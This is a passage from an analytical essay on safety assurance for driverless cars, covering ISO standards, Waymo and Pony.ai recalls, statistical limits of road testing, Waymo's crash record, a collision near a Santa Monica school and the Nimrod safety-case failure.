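ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard, deals with faults. Engineers model the system, work out what happens when each component malfunctions, and eliminate the dangerous malfunctions or add measures against them. This makes the system robust in Burton and McDermid's sense, meaning that it can cope with events its designers foresaw.

ISO 21448 also covers functional insufficiencies, which can make a car dangerous even when every part is working. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency. For example, a camera may always cope poorly with glare but become dangerous only when the sun is low. Developers are supposed to keep searching for triggering conditions. When they find one, they change the design or restrict where and when the vehicle operates. They then argue that the conditions they have not found are sufficiently unlikely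 to cause harm.

Waymo's flood recall fits ISO 21448 much better than ISO 26262. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filled in, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

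Waymo reported no broken part, and the sensors had detected the danger. The weakness was in the car's response to the triggering condition, deep water on a fast road, where it might slow down but not stop. Stopping for all water would create another hazard, as when some earlier Waymo cars stopped in traffic for small puddles. SFist suggests the newer behaviour was an overcorrection, which is plausible but only a guess.

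Waymo restricted its service on the day of the accident, using weather controls and map changes to keep taxis off faster roads that might flood. These restrictions make a taxi less likely to meet deep water, but they do not change how it responds to deep water if the forecast is wrong. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing a final remedy, and the agency required it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

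Companies can roughly estimate how often they will meet new triggering conditions. Suppose a company's taxis drive a million miles and meet 12 kinds of triggering condition exactly once each. The Good–Turing estimate is that new kinds will appear at a rate of about 12 per million miles, at least at first. However, the estimate is valid only if the roads and the software stay the same, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new conditions will be.

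Burton and McDermid object that ISO 21448 lacks guidance on setting a numerical limit for the unknown conditions that remain. They expect some always to remain, especially complicated combinations of circumstances, so they want systems that can cope with unforeseen events as well as foreseen ones. They also find the standard's focus on technical limits too narrow, and propose the wider idea of a "systemic failure", which comes from interactions among the parts or with the surroundings and can also involve managers and regulators.

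Aircraft had accidents of this kind long before driverless cars. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed in Warsaw on a wet runway, with one main wheel touching down well before the other. The braking logic did not register that the aircraft was on the ground, so it held back the spoilers and reverse thrust for about nine seconds. Although the logic worked as specified, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Such accidents show that the fault-based argument was never complete for conventional systems. It was a better approximation for them than for autonomous systems because their designers had fewer situations to judge correctly.

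### When nobody can take over

ISO 26262's hazard ratings take the driver into account. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and by how easily the people involved could avoid harm (controllability). A sudden loss of power steering, for instance, gets a milder rating if most drivers could still stop the car. If the car has no driver, the company cannot rely on a driver's response, so the same fault can require a stricter design.

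On 28 October 2021, Pony.ai, a developer of driverless cars, was testing one of its cars in Fremont, California, when a diagnostic program wrongly reported a mismatch in the car's location. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), which Pony.ai filled in, traces the error to rounding. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 ordinarily differs from 0.3 by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. A program that compares such numbers should ignore tiny differences, but Pony.ai's program treated one as a real mismatch and shut down the automated driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign on the median. Nobody was injured.

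The rounding mistake was an ordinary software fault, of a kind that programmers have known about for decades and that code reviews and tests can catch. Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected systems the next day. The shutdown was dangerous because if an ADS shuts down in a moving car with nobody ready to take over, nobody is driving. By contrast, an interlocking that detects an internal error can turn its signals red to stop the trains, and a lane-keeping system can switch itself off and leave the steering to the driver.

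According to the California State Assembly, California now requires manufacturers to describe how a driverless car comes to a controlled stop after a system failure, even if the automated driving system cannot reach a minimal risk condition.

Passengers can't be relied on to take over as a driver would. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo taxi when it drove into a freeway construction zone and had no way of taking control. Remote staff can help one taxi in difficulty, but many taxis may need them at once. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic signals in San Francisco. According to Waymo's account in SFist, its cars then sent remote staff more requests for confirmation at junctions than they could handle. Some cars stalled and added to the gridlock.

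Suppose a company runs 800 taxis, and each needs one minute of help from staff every two hours. On average, about seven staff are busy. If a blackout makes every taxi need that minute of help every three minutes instead, the company needs about 267 staff. Its safety argument should therefore cover the worst hour as well as the average one.

Human takeover is not reliable in conventional systems either. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct unwanted nose-down commands from the 737 MAX's flight software, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The Tempe operator was in her seat but did not prevent the crash. A safety argument that relies on human takeover may therefore be weaker than it appears. A taxi company that has to do without it may examine the problem more honestly, but it loses a safeguard that often works.

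### A design that keeps changing

An interlocking may run for decades with few changes, and engineers can reassess each change before it enters service. Waymo added freeway driving to its service only in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. By June 2026, it had recalled every vehicle able to drive on freeways without a driver.

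In April 2026, Waymo taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks on six occasions. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its service identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

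Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the update on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the update.

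According to Rivers' account of the new recall documents, Waymo had 11 more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) connects this recall with the one in June.

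It is hard to tell how much the June update helped, because the fleet had grown, the later closures may have looked different, and nobody can compare the rates without the number of freeway miles. But the update clearly did not remove the hazard, and a safety case that assumed it had would have been proved wrong by October.

Frequent changes also have advantages. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in about two weeks, whereas an ordinary recall depends on owners bringing their cars to a garage. Conventional systems change too, as when airlines update their software or railways rebuild junctions. But a driverless taxi company changes its system so often that it needs a routine way to decide which evidence still applies to each release.

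### Failure rates and learned components

Known failure rates let engineers calculate the benefit of spare parts. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers that vote, and the system fails if at least two of them fail in the same hour. If each fails with probability p, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

P = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 1 in 10,000, this is about 3 in 100 million.

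Software that has learned to detect pedestrians from examples has no single p of this kind, because its chance of a miss depends on the scene. Let θ be the chance of a miss in a particular scene, and p the average of θ over all scenes. Suppose the company adds a second detector that finds the same scenes difficult but otherwise errs independently. The chance that both miss is the average of θ², which equals

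p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty changes from scene to scene. If each detector misses 10% of pedestrians in the 1% of scenes with low sun, and none elsewhere, then p is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two miss rates suggests that both detectors miss one pedestrian in a million. The true figure is one in 10,000, a hundred times worse.

Eckhardt and Lee published this result in 1985 for ordinary programs written by separate teams. Conventional software has never had failure rates like those of a relay or a valve. ISO 26262 sets numerical limits for random hardware failures but relies on rigorous development for software. Recall forms show a similar difference between software and physical parts. Waymo and Pony.ai each estimated that 100% of the recalled systems had the defect, because every copy of the software has the same flaw. Autonomy makes this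 old problem larger by giving software more decisions to make.

Pony.ai gave the exact cause, the rounding error, on its recall form, while Waymo left the space for the cause empty in its flood and construction-zone reports. Some cases are hard to classify from outside the company. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), a letter to the developer Avride, concerns 223 systems that might change lanes or merge without yielding. This could result from a coding mistake or from poor driving judgement that the designers had overlooked, and engineers would need different methods to find each.

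*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), from a project on driverless vehicles, advises developers not to assume that different components fail independently, and to measure the dependence between failures where they can. It also recommends safety monitors, which check the vehicle and its surroundings so that less depends on the learned component. A simple monitor might brake whenever lidar detects a solid object in the taxi's path, however the learned software classifies it. Such a monitor would not have kept the Waymo taxi out of the water, because the taxi had detected the danger and the response its designers had chosen was wrong.

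Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that some learned vision software may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that tiny changes to one picture will not alter its classification, but such a proof does little to support a claim about real streets. Planning software is more promising because engineers can state a rule such as "never plan a path through an occupied space" and check it. Conventional tools still help with the ordinary code around a learned component, such as the program that prepares the training pictures, where a bug could make the detector less accurate.

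The University of York's AMLAS (*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, 2021) sets out what a developer should argue about a learned component. It has six stages, each with its own argument pattern, and works alongside SACE, York's method for the whole system. For a pedestrian detector, the stages would be roughly these:

- **Scope:** The developer establishes what the detector does in the taxi and which safety requirements it has to meet.
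- **Requirements:** The developer turns these into measurable targets, such as the share of pedestrians that the detector must find at 40 metres, by day and in rain.
- **Data:** The developer justifies the pictures as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
- **Learning:** The developer justifies the type of model and how the team trained it.
- **Verification:** Testers use pictures that the developers did not use in training.
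- **Deployment:** The developer checks that the detector still meets its requirements inside the taxi.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the two car standards to artificial intelligence. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs as well as by errors and hardware faults. It requires developers to set safety requirements for the AI component, analyse and test it, monitor it in use, manage its datasets throughout their life, and write an assurance argument. Neither AMLAS nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

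Both make the developer's reasoning easier to challenge, but "complete" data is as hard to define as complete behaviour. A dataset could contain thousands of examples of construction cones and still lack an arrangement that causes a taxi to drive between them.

### What compliance with a standard can establish

Compliance with a standard is strong evidence of safety when many systems built to it have long records of safe service. Airliner software has such a record, even though Rushby found an ambiguous objective in its guidelines. But compliance does not prove safety, since the American authorities had certified the 737 MAX before its two crashes. The newer standards may earn similar trust, but ISO 21448 dates only from 2022, and driving systems have changed considerably since then.

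One recent design uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving commands and an explanation in words. A passenger could tell such a car to overtake or reverse. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* that existing methods do not address the hazards of following such instructions. They offer one GSN pattern for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

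They tried the patterns on SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator. They began with the hazard analysis and risk assessment that carmakers use under ISO 26262. They listed five functions of the system, including the rejection of dangerous instructions, and nine manoeuvres, such as overtaking, stopping and reversing. They then considered what would happen if a function malfunctioned during each manoeuvre, rated the risk and set safety goals. They also added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car carries out a safe instruction. The results supplied the lower-level claims of the safety case.

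The outline is useful, but the case is still far from supporting a car on a real road. Its claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe applies to a simulator with randomly moving traffic and pedestrians. Part of the reason for accepting safe instructions is that refusing them could lower the system's score in the simulator. The list of nine manoeuvres also includes little about the vehicle's surroundings. It contains "Vehicle remaining at constant speed", but an analyst would still have to think of the possibility of deep water ahead. Yu and colleagues recognise that an instruction's safety depends on its context, and they leave ambiguous and hostile instructions to future work.

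In a conventional system, the six premises support one another. An incomplete specification matters less if a pilot can correct the result, and a missed hazard is more likely to come to light if the design stays the same for 20 years. A driverless taxi can lose several of these supports together. Nobody may be there to correct a bad decision, and a software update may have changed the behaviour since the last test. Each difference on its own is one of degree, but together they are large enough to require a different argument:

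| Premise | Conventional justification | Autonomous justification | Relevant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | A finite set of rules that engineers can check thoroughly | A defined domain and rules, with a continuing search for situations they omit | A taxi tried to overtake a police roadblock |
| Accidents come from failures | Analysis of faults, with spare parts and safe shutdowns | The same, plus a search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | A taxi detected flood water and drove on |
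| Human takeover | Trained people with enough time and information to act | A vehicle that can stop safely by itself, and enough remote staff for the worst hour | Pony.ai's system shut down in a moving car |
| Stable design | Approval of one version, with a review of each rare change | A routine check of which evidence still applies after each release or change of domain | Closed-lane incidents continued after Waymo's June update |
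| Known failure rates | Records of how often parts fail, with evidence that they fail independently | Performance measured in each condition, tests for shared errors, and monitors | Every recalled copy of the software had the defect |
| Compliance | A standard with a long record of safe service | Newer standards as a minimum, plus a specific argument and evidence from service | Yu and colleagues had to write new patterns for language instructions |

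## How safe is safe enough, and what driving data can show

The standards for driverless cars do not specify how many people the cars may injure. Somebody has to choose an acceptance criterion, and premise 4 of the safety argument is that the residual risk meets it. At least five criteria are in use, and the same taxi can pass one and fail another. Suppose the average human driver in the taxi company's district has four injury crashes per million miles, a careful and competent driver would have two, and the taxis have three.

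### Five acceptance criteria

British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Since the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, whoever creates a risk has had to keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a better sensor would cost the taxi company £3 million and prevent one death, which its economists value at £2 million, the company should buy it, because the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly. At £50 million it could probably refuse. ALARP does not depend on how well people drive. Three crashes per million miles is too many if the company could cheaply reduce them to two. HSE also sets upper limits, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of death each year for a member of the public, so that companies can't use expense to excuse a serious danger.

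French railway engineers used a different rule, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) suggest applying this rule to systems with learned components, and human performance is one possible comparison. The taxis pass because three is less than four. They would also pass if they injured more cyclists than human drivers do, as long as they injured few enough people in cars to offset the difference.

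In 2017, a German government ethics commission adopted the principle of a positive risk balance, advising that automated driving be licensed only if it promised less harm than human driving. The argument for such a modest requirement is that delaying deployment leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

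Waymo's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is also how ISO 26262 defines safety. The standard treats a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards, so no crash rate can settle whether a risk is unreasonable. If Waymo's taxis tended to drive past stopped school buses, most people would probably find the risk unreasonable even if the taxis crashed less than human drivers overall.

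The British standard of the careful and competent driver excludes the drunk, distracted and reckless driving that raises the average crash rate. The taxis fail this standard because they have three crashes where a careful driver would have two. The standard allows for some crashes, since even a careful driver can't avoid every child who runs into the road. Its main difficulty is that nobody records careful drivers' mileage separately, so a company could look up the average of four crashes but would have to estimate the careful driver's two.

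### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without killing anybody, and the company wants to claim a death rate below r per mile. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate r, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The company can make its claim with confidence C once this probability has fallen to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C)/r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock published this result in the RAND study *Driving to Safety* (2016) and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

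If the fleet has had one death, the company needs more miles. The probability of at most one death is e^(−rn)(1 + rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 4.74. Rarer events need more miles too, such as deaths in one small group of road users:

| Rate to beat, per 100 million miles | Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 0 | 275 million |
| 1.09 | 1 | 435 million |
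| 0.1 | 0 | 3.0 billion |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.7 billion |

A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so it would probably fail this test.

The formula also relies on assumptions that driverless fleets tend to violate. The rate has to stay constant, so a company that changes its software should, strictly speaking, start counting again. The miles must also be representative of future driving. For example, 275 million miles in Phoenix would be almost no evidence about driving in snow.

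### What a good record proves

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published an argument about the limits of testing. Suppose an assessor begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then learns only that a system has run for n miles without a failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it will run for another m miles without a failure is n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. After 275 million miles without a death, the assessor could give no better than even odds that the next 275 million would also pass without one. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about aircraft software, where the target of one failure per billion hours would take more than 100,000 years to test on a single machine.

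The assessor can conclude more if she has other reasons to trust the system, such as a thorough hazard analysis. To include them in an ordinary Bayesian calculation, she would have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which hardly anybody could honestly do. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others have developed, requires only one or two probabilities and fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

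For example, the safety case might make her 90% confident, before any driving, that the taxis' death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate r. The least favourable assumption puts all of that 90% at exactly a tenth of r. It puts the other 10% just above r, because a fleet only slightly worse than human drivers is the kind of unacceptable fleet most likely to get through the test without a death. After n miles without one, her confidence that the taxis are no worse than human drivers is at least

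0.9e^(−rn/10) / [0.9e^(−rn/10) + 0.1e^(−rn)]

With r at 1.09 per 100 million miles, this reaches 95% after about 76 million miles. If the safety case had made her only 50% confident, she would need about 300 million miles, so a weak argument does not reduce the driving required.

The method depends on whether her 90% confidence is justified. That confidence has to come from something other than the miles she is about to count, and an incomplete hazard log could make it much too high. Dong and colleagues try to provide part of it by testing the learned components and weighting the results by how often the system will meet each kind of input.

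### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The rates come from Waymo's data, and the intervals are calculated from the numbers of crashes, assuming the human rates are exact.

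| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injury in a collision with a pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.34 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. It may slightly overstate Waymo's safety, because the company relies on police reports for this category and marks a case as "unknown" if it has not obtained one.

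Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The most recent of these papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmarks.

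The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Its preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), has not yet been peer reviewed. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even slight scrapes, which human drivers often don't report. The researchers therefore read 736 reports of crashes involving driverless cars from several companies, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have told the police about 22% of them. On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

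Their results for smaller groups were much less certain. Waymo had three such crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The data were therefore consistent with its cars being much safer for cyclists or more than three times as dangerous. Waymo's later data cover five times as many miles and show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than for human drivers.

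### Which human drivers

Estimates of how often human drivers have injury crashes in San Francisco depend heavily on the method. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which can be more dangerous, and adds an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues count only police-recorded crashes, over the whole urban area. Waymo does better than human drivers on either benchmark. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

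It is also easy to make human drivers look too safe by counting crashes instead of the vehicles involved. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so a fair comparison counts every vehicle in the human crashes. Counting only the crashes would nearly halve the human rate per mile.

Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the same complaint in its title. Waymo replies that nobody has the mileage figures to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, but it cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used newer cars as a tougher benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had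 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than all cars. A careful driver would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's, so on these streets Waymo may well meet the British standard on average.

Some of the reduction in injuries arises because Waymo cars often have nobody inside who could be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which airbags went off fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. That is a good reason to think that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction.

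None of this evidence covers other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with Uber's human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the Uber drivers' and Cruise's was higher, but the samples were too small to support a conclusion about safety. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers because other companies publish little or no mileage. Companies in California must now report their mileage to the state.

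### Deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge its effect on deaths. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Over 50 million miles, a fleet no safer than these drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes and have a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo had none over that distance, which is weak evidence that it is safer than these drivers.

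Waymo has since been in three such crashes, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In two of them, human drivers rear-ended empty Waymo cars. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of an empty Waymo. The Waymo cars were not considered at fault, but a fair comparison with human drivers has to include these crashes, because the human figures also include drivers who were not to blame.

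Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so Waymo's record is encouraging but inconclusive. If Waymo has no further fatal crashes, it will need about 350 million miles in total to show with 95% confidence that its fleet is safer than human drivers, and even that result would cover a mixture of old and new software.

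### What a fleet average hides

Waymo's figures combine every version of its software that has driven without a human driver. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million of the miles, it would add about seven crashes to a total of roughly 183. The overall reduction would fall only from 82.1% to 81.5%. Analyzing the new version's data separately would help, but over 10 million miles a standard statistical test would detect the doubling only about two-thirds of the time.

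Waymo replies that smaller samples give weaker statistics, that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking also pool different systems. It relies on its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. This is a reasonable defence of the research method, but a good crash record pooled across versions can't replace the safety case for the version now on the road.

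Critics also worry about people who are especially at risk. Waymo can address this concern for pedestrians as a group, since even the low end of the interval is an 84% reduction. But its list of crash types does not separate children from adults, or wheelchair users from other pedestrians. A fleet could drive badly outside schools in the morning without visibly changing an average over 271 million miles.

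### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi that had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl near the school. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, the girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the street and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi was travelling at 17 miles an hour and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries. The taxi stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistant called the emergency services before directing it to the kerb. This part of the response went much better than in the Cruise crash.

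Waymo says the taxi had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child. It also says that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so that impact would have had more than five times the energy. If the model is right, the taxi reacted better than a good driver would have. The NTSB has not yet published an impact speed or a probable cause.

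The model's human driver starts at the taxi's speed, so the comparison leaves out whether the taxi should have been going more slowly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the taxi showed "appropriate caution", given the time of day and the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

By Waymo's figures, if the taxi had been travelling at 15 miles an hour instead of 17 and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before it reached the girl's path. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its initial speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15.

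The collision happened about 40 feet past the end of a school zone, where the speed limit rose from 15 to 25 miles an hour. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the taxi had probably been speeding moments earlier. This is plausible, since a car at 17 miles an hour covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. However, the NTSB does not give the taxi's speed inside the zone, and the taxi could have accelerated after leaving. Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers.

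Whether the collision was acceptable depends on the criterion. A single minor injury can't show whether a fleet achieves a positive risk balance. Under ALARP, Waymo would have to show why its taxis should not pass schools more slowly at drop-off time, and a few extra seconds per trip would hardly be disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Under the careful and competent driver criterion, the comparison with a human braking from 17 miles an hour covers only the last second or two, and a careful driver might already have slowed down. To argue that the risk was reasonable, Waymo would have to show that it had considered children crossing just beyond the end of a school zone. *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* quotes the company's statement that the event "demonstrates the critical value of our safety systems". If the speeds are right, that is a fair description of the braking,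 but it does not establish whether the taxi approached carefully enough.

### Warnings that come before crashes

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the taxi's software prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the taxi drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Nobody crashed, so the incident does not affect any crash rate.

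The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Austin's school district has documented 19 such violations by Waymo cars. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA is now reviewing happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

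Counting violations gives an earlier warning than counting injured children, but the total mixes violations with different causes. Better software might stop a taxi from setting off by itself when it should wait, but it would not help if the taxi waited correctly and a remote assistant then told it the wrong thing. An analyst who had included the remote staff in a drawing of the control structure would know to count these two kinds of violation separately.

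California's new reporting rules show how a theory of accidents can influence which warning signs are measured. According to the California State Assembly, companies must report when a test car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, but only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The Assembly's paper introduces this requirement after discussing rear-end collisions and complaints that Cruise's cars braked too hard. Monitoring faster roads makes sense for accidents of that kind.

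By Waymo's account, the Santa Monica taxi slowed by about 5 metres per second before it hit the girl. If it had braked just as hard and missed her, Waymo would not have had to report the braking, because the taxi was in commercial service, not on test, and the street had a 25 mph limit. A regulator worried about children stepping out between parked cars would want reports of hard braking on slow streets near schools, from commercial taxis as well as test cars.

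## How a safety argument goes wrong, on paper and in service

Counting warning signs in service helps a company whose safety argument was reasonable to begin with. Some safety cases are already wrong when a manager signs them, as the British government learned after it lost a military aircraft in 2006. Others are reasonable at first but fail when the software or the streets change and premise 5 stops being true. Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses began this way, after a software release in August 2025.

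### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, reviewed the loss for the government and concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably touched a duct carrying air from the engines at several hundred degrees. The duct's insulation had gaps. Parts of the duct dated from the original design, and the RAF had added air-to-air refuelling in 1982, during the Falklands War.

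The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had written a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But by Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, an assessor who knew only that there had been no such fire in 30 years could give no better than even odds of another 30 years without one.

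The engineers searched the aircraft for hazards but did not recognise the danger from the duct. BAE also left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives gave the Ministry the impression that the job was complete, and that neither the Ministry's team nor QinetiQ checked closely enough to discover otherwise.

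Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave also thought that the aircraft would have survived if the people who prepared the case had worked with proper skill and care. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, but a hot duct close to fuel is among the most familiar fire hazards to aircraft engineers. A diagram of the case could still have looked complete, because even a hazard marked "open" would have had its own box.

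### Leveson's objection

In 2011 Nancy Leveson, the creator of STAMP, argued that safety cases encourage this kind of failure. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read doubtful results favourably, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. A student who guessed "numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and learn that this set also obeyed the rule. The rule was any three rising numbers, and only six students got it right the first time they announced an answer. Trying a set that broke the guess, such as 1, 2, 10, would have shown that the guess was wrong.

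According to Hawkins, Leveson complains that companies often write the safety case after finishing the design, when it can no longer influence anything, and that they treat it as paperwork. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, reject the idea that companies always write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible danger.

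Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. This is compatible with writing a safety case, since the taxi company needs a hazard analysis for premise 2 anyway. Her objection is stronger at the next step, when somebody has to argue that the safety requirements control the hazards the analysts found. An engineer who wants to launch may be too easily convinced that they do.

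### Arguing by removing doubts

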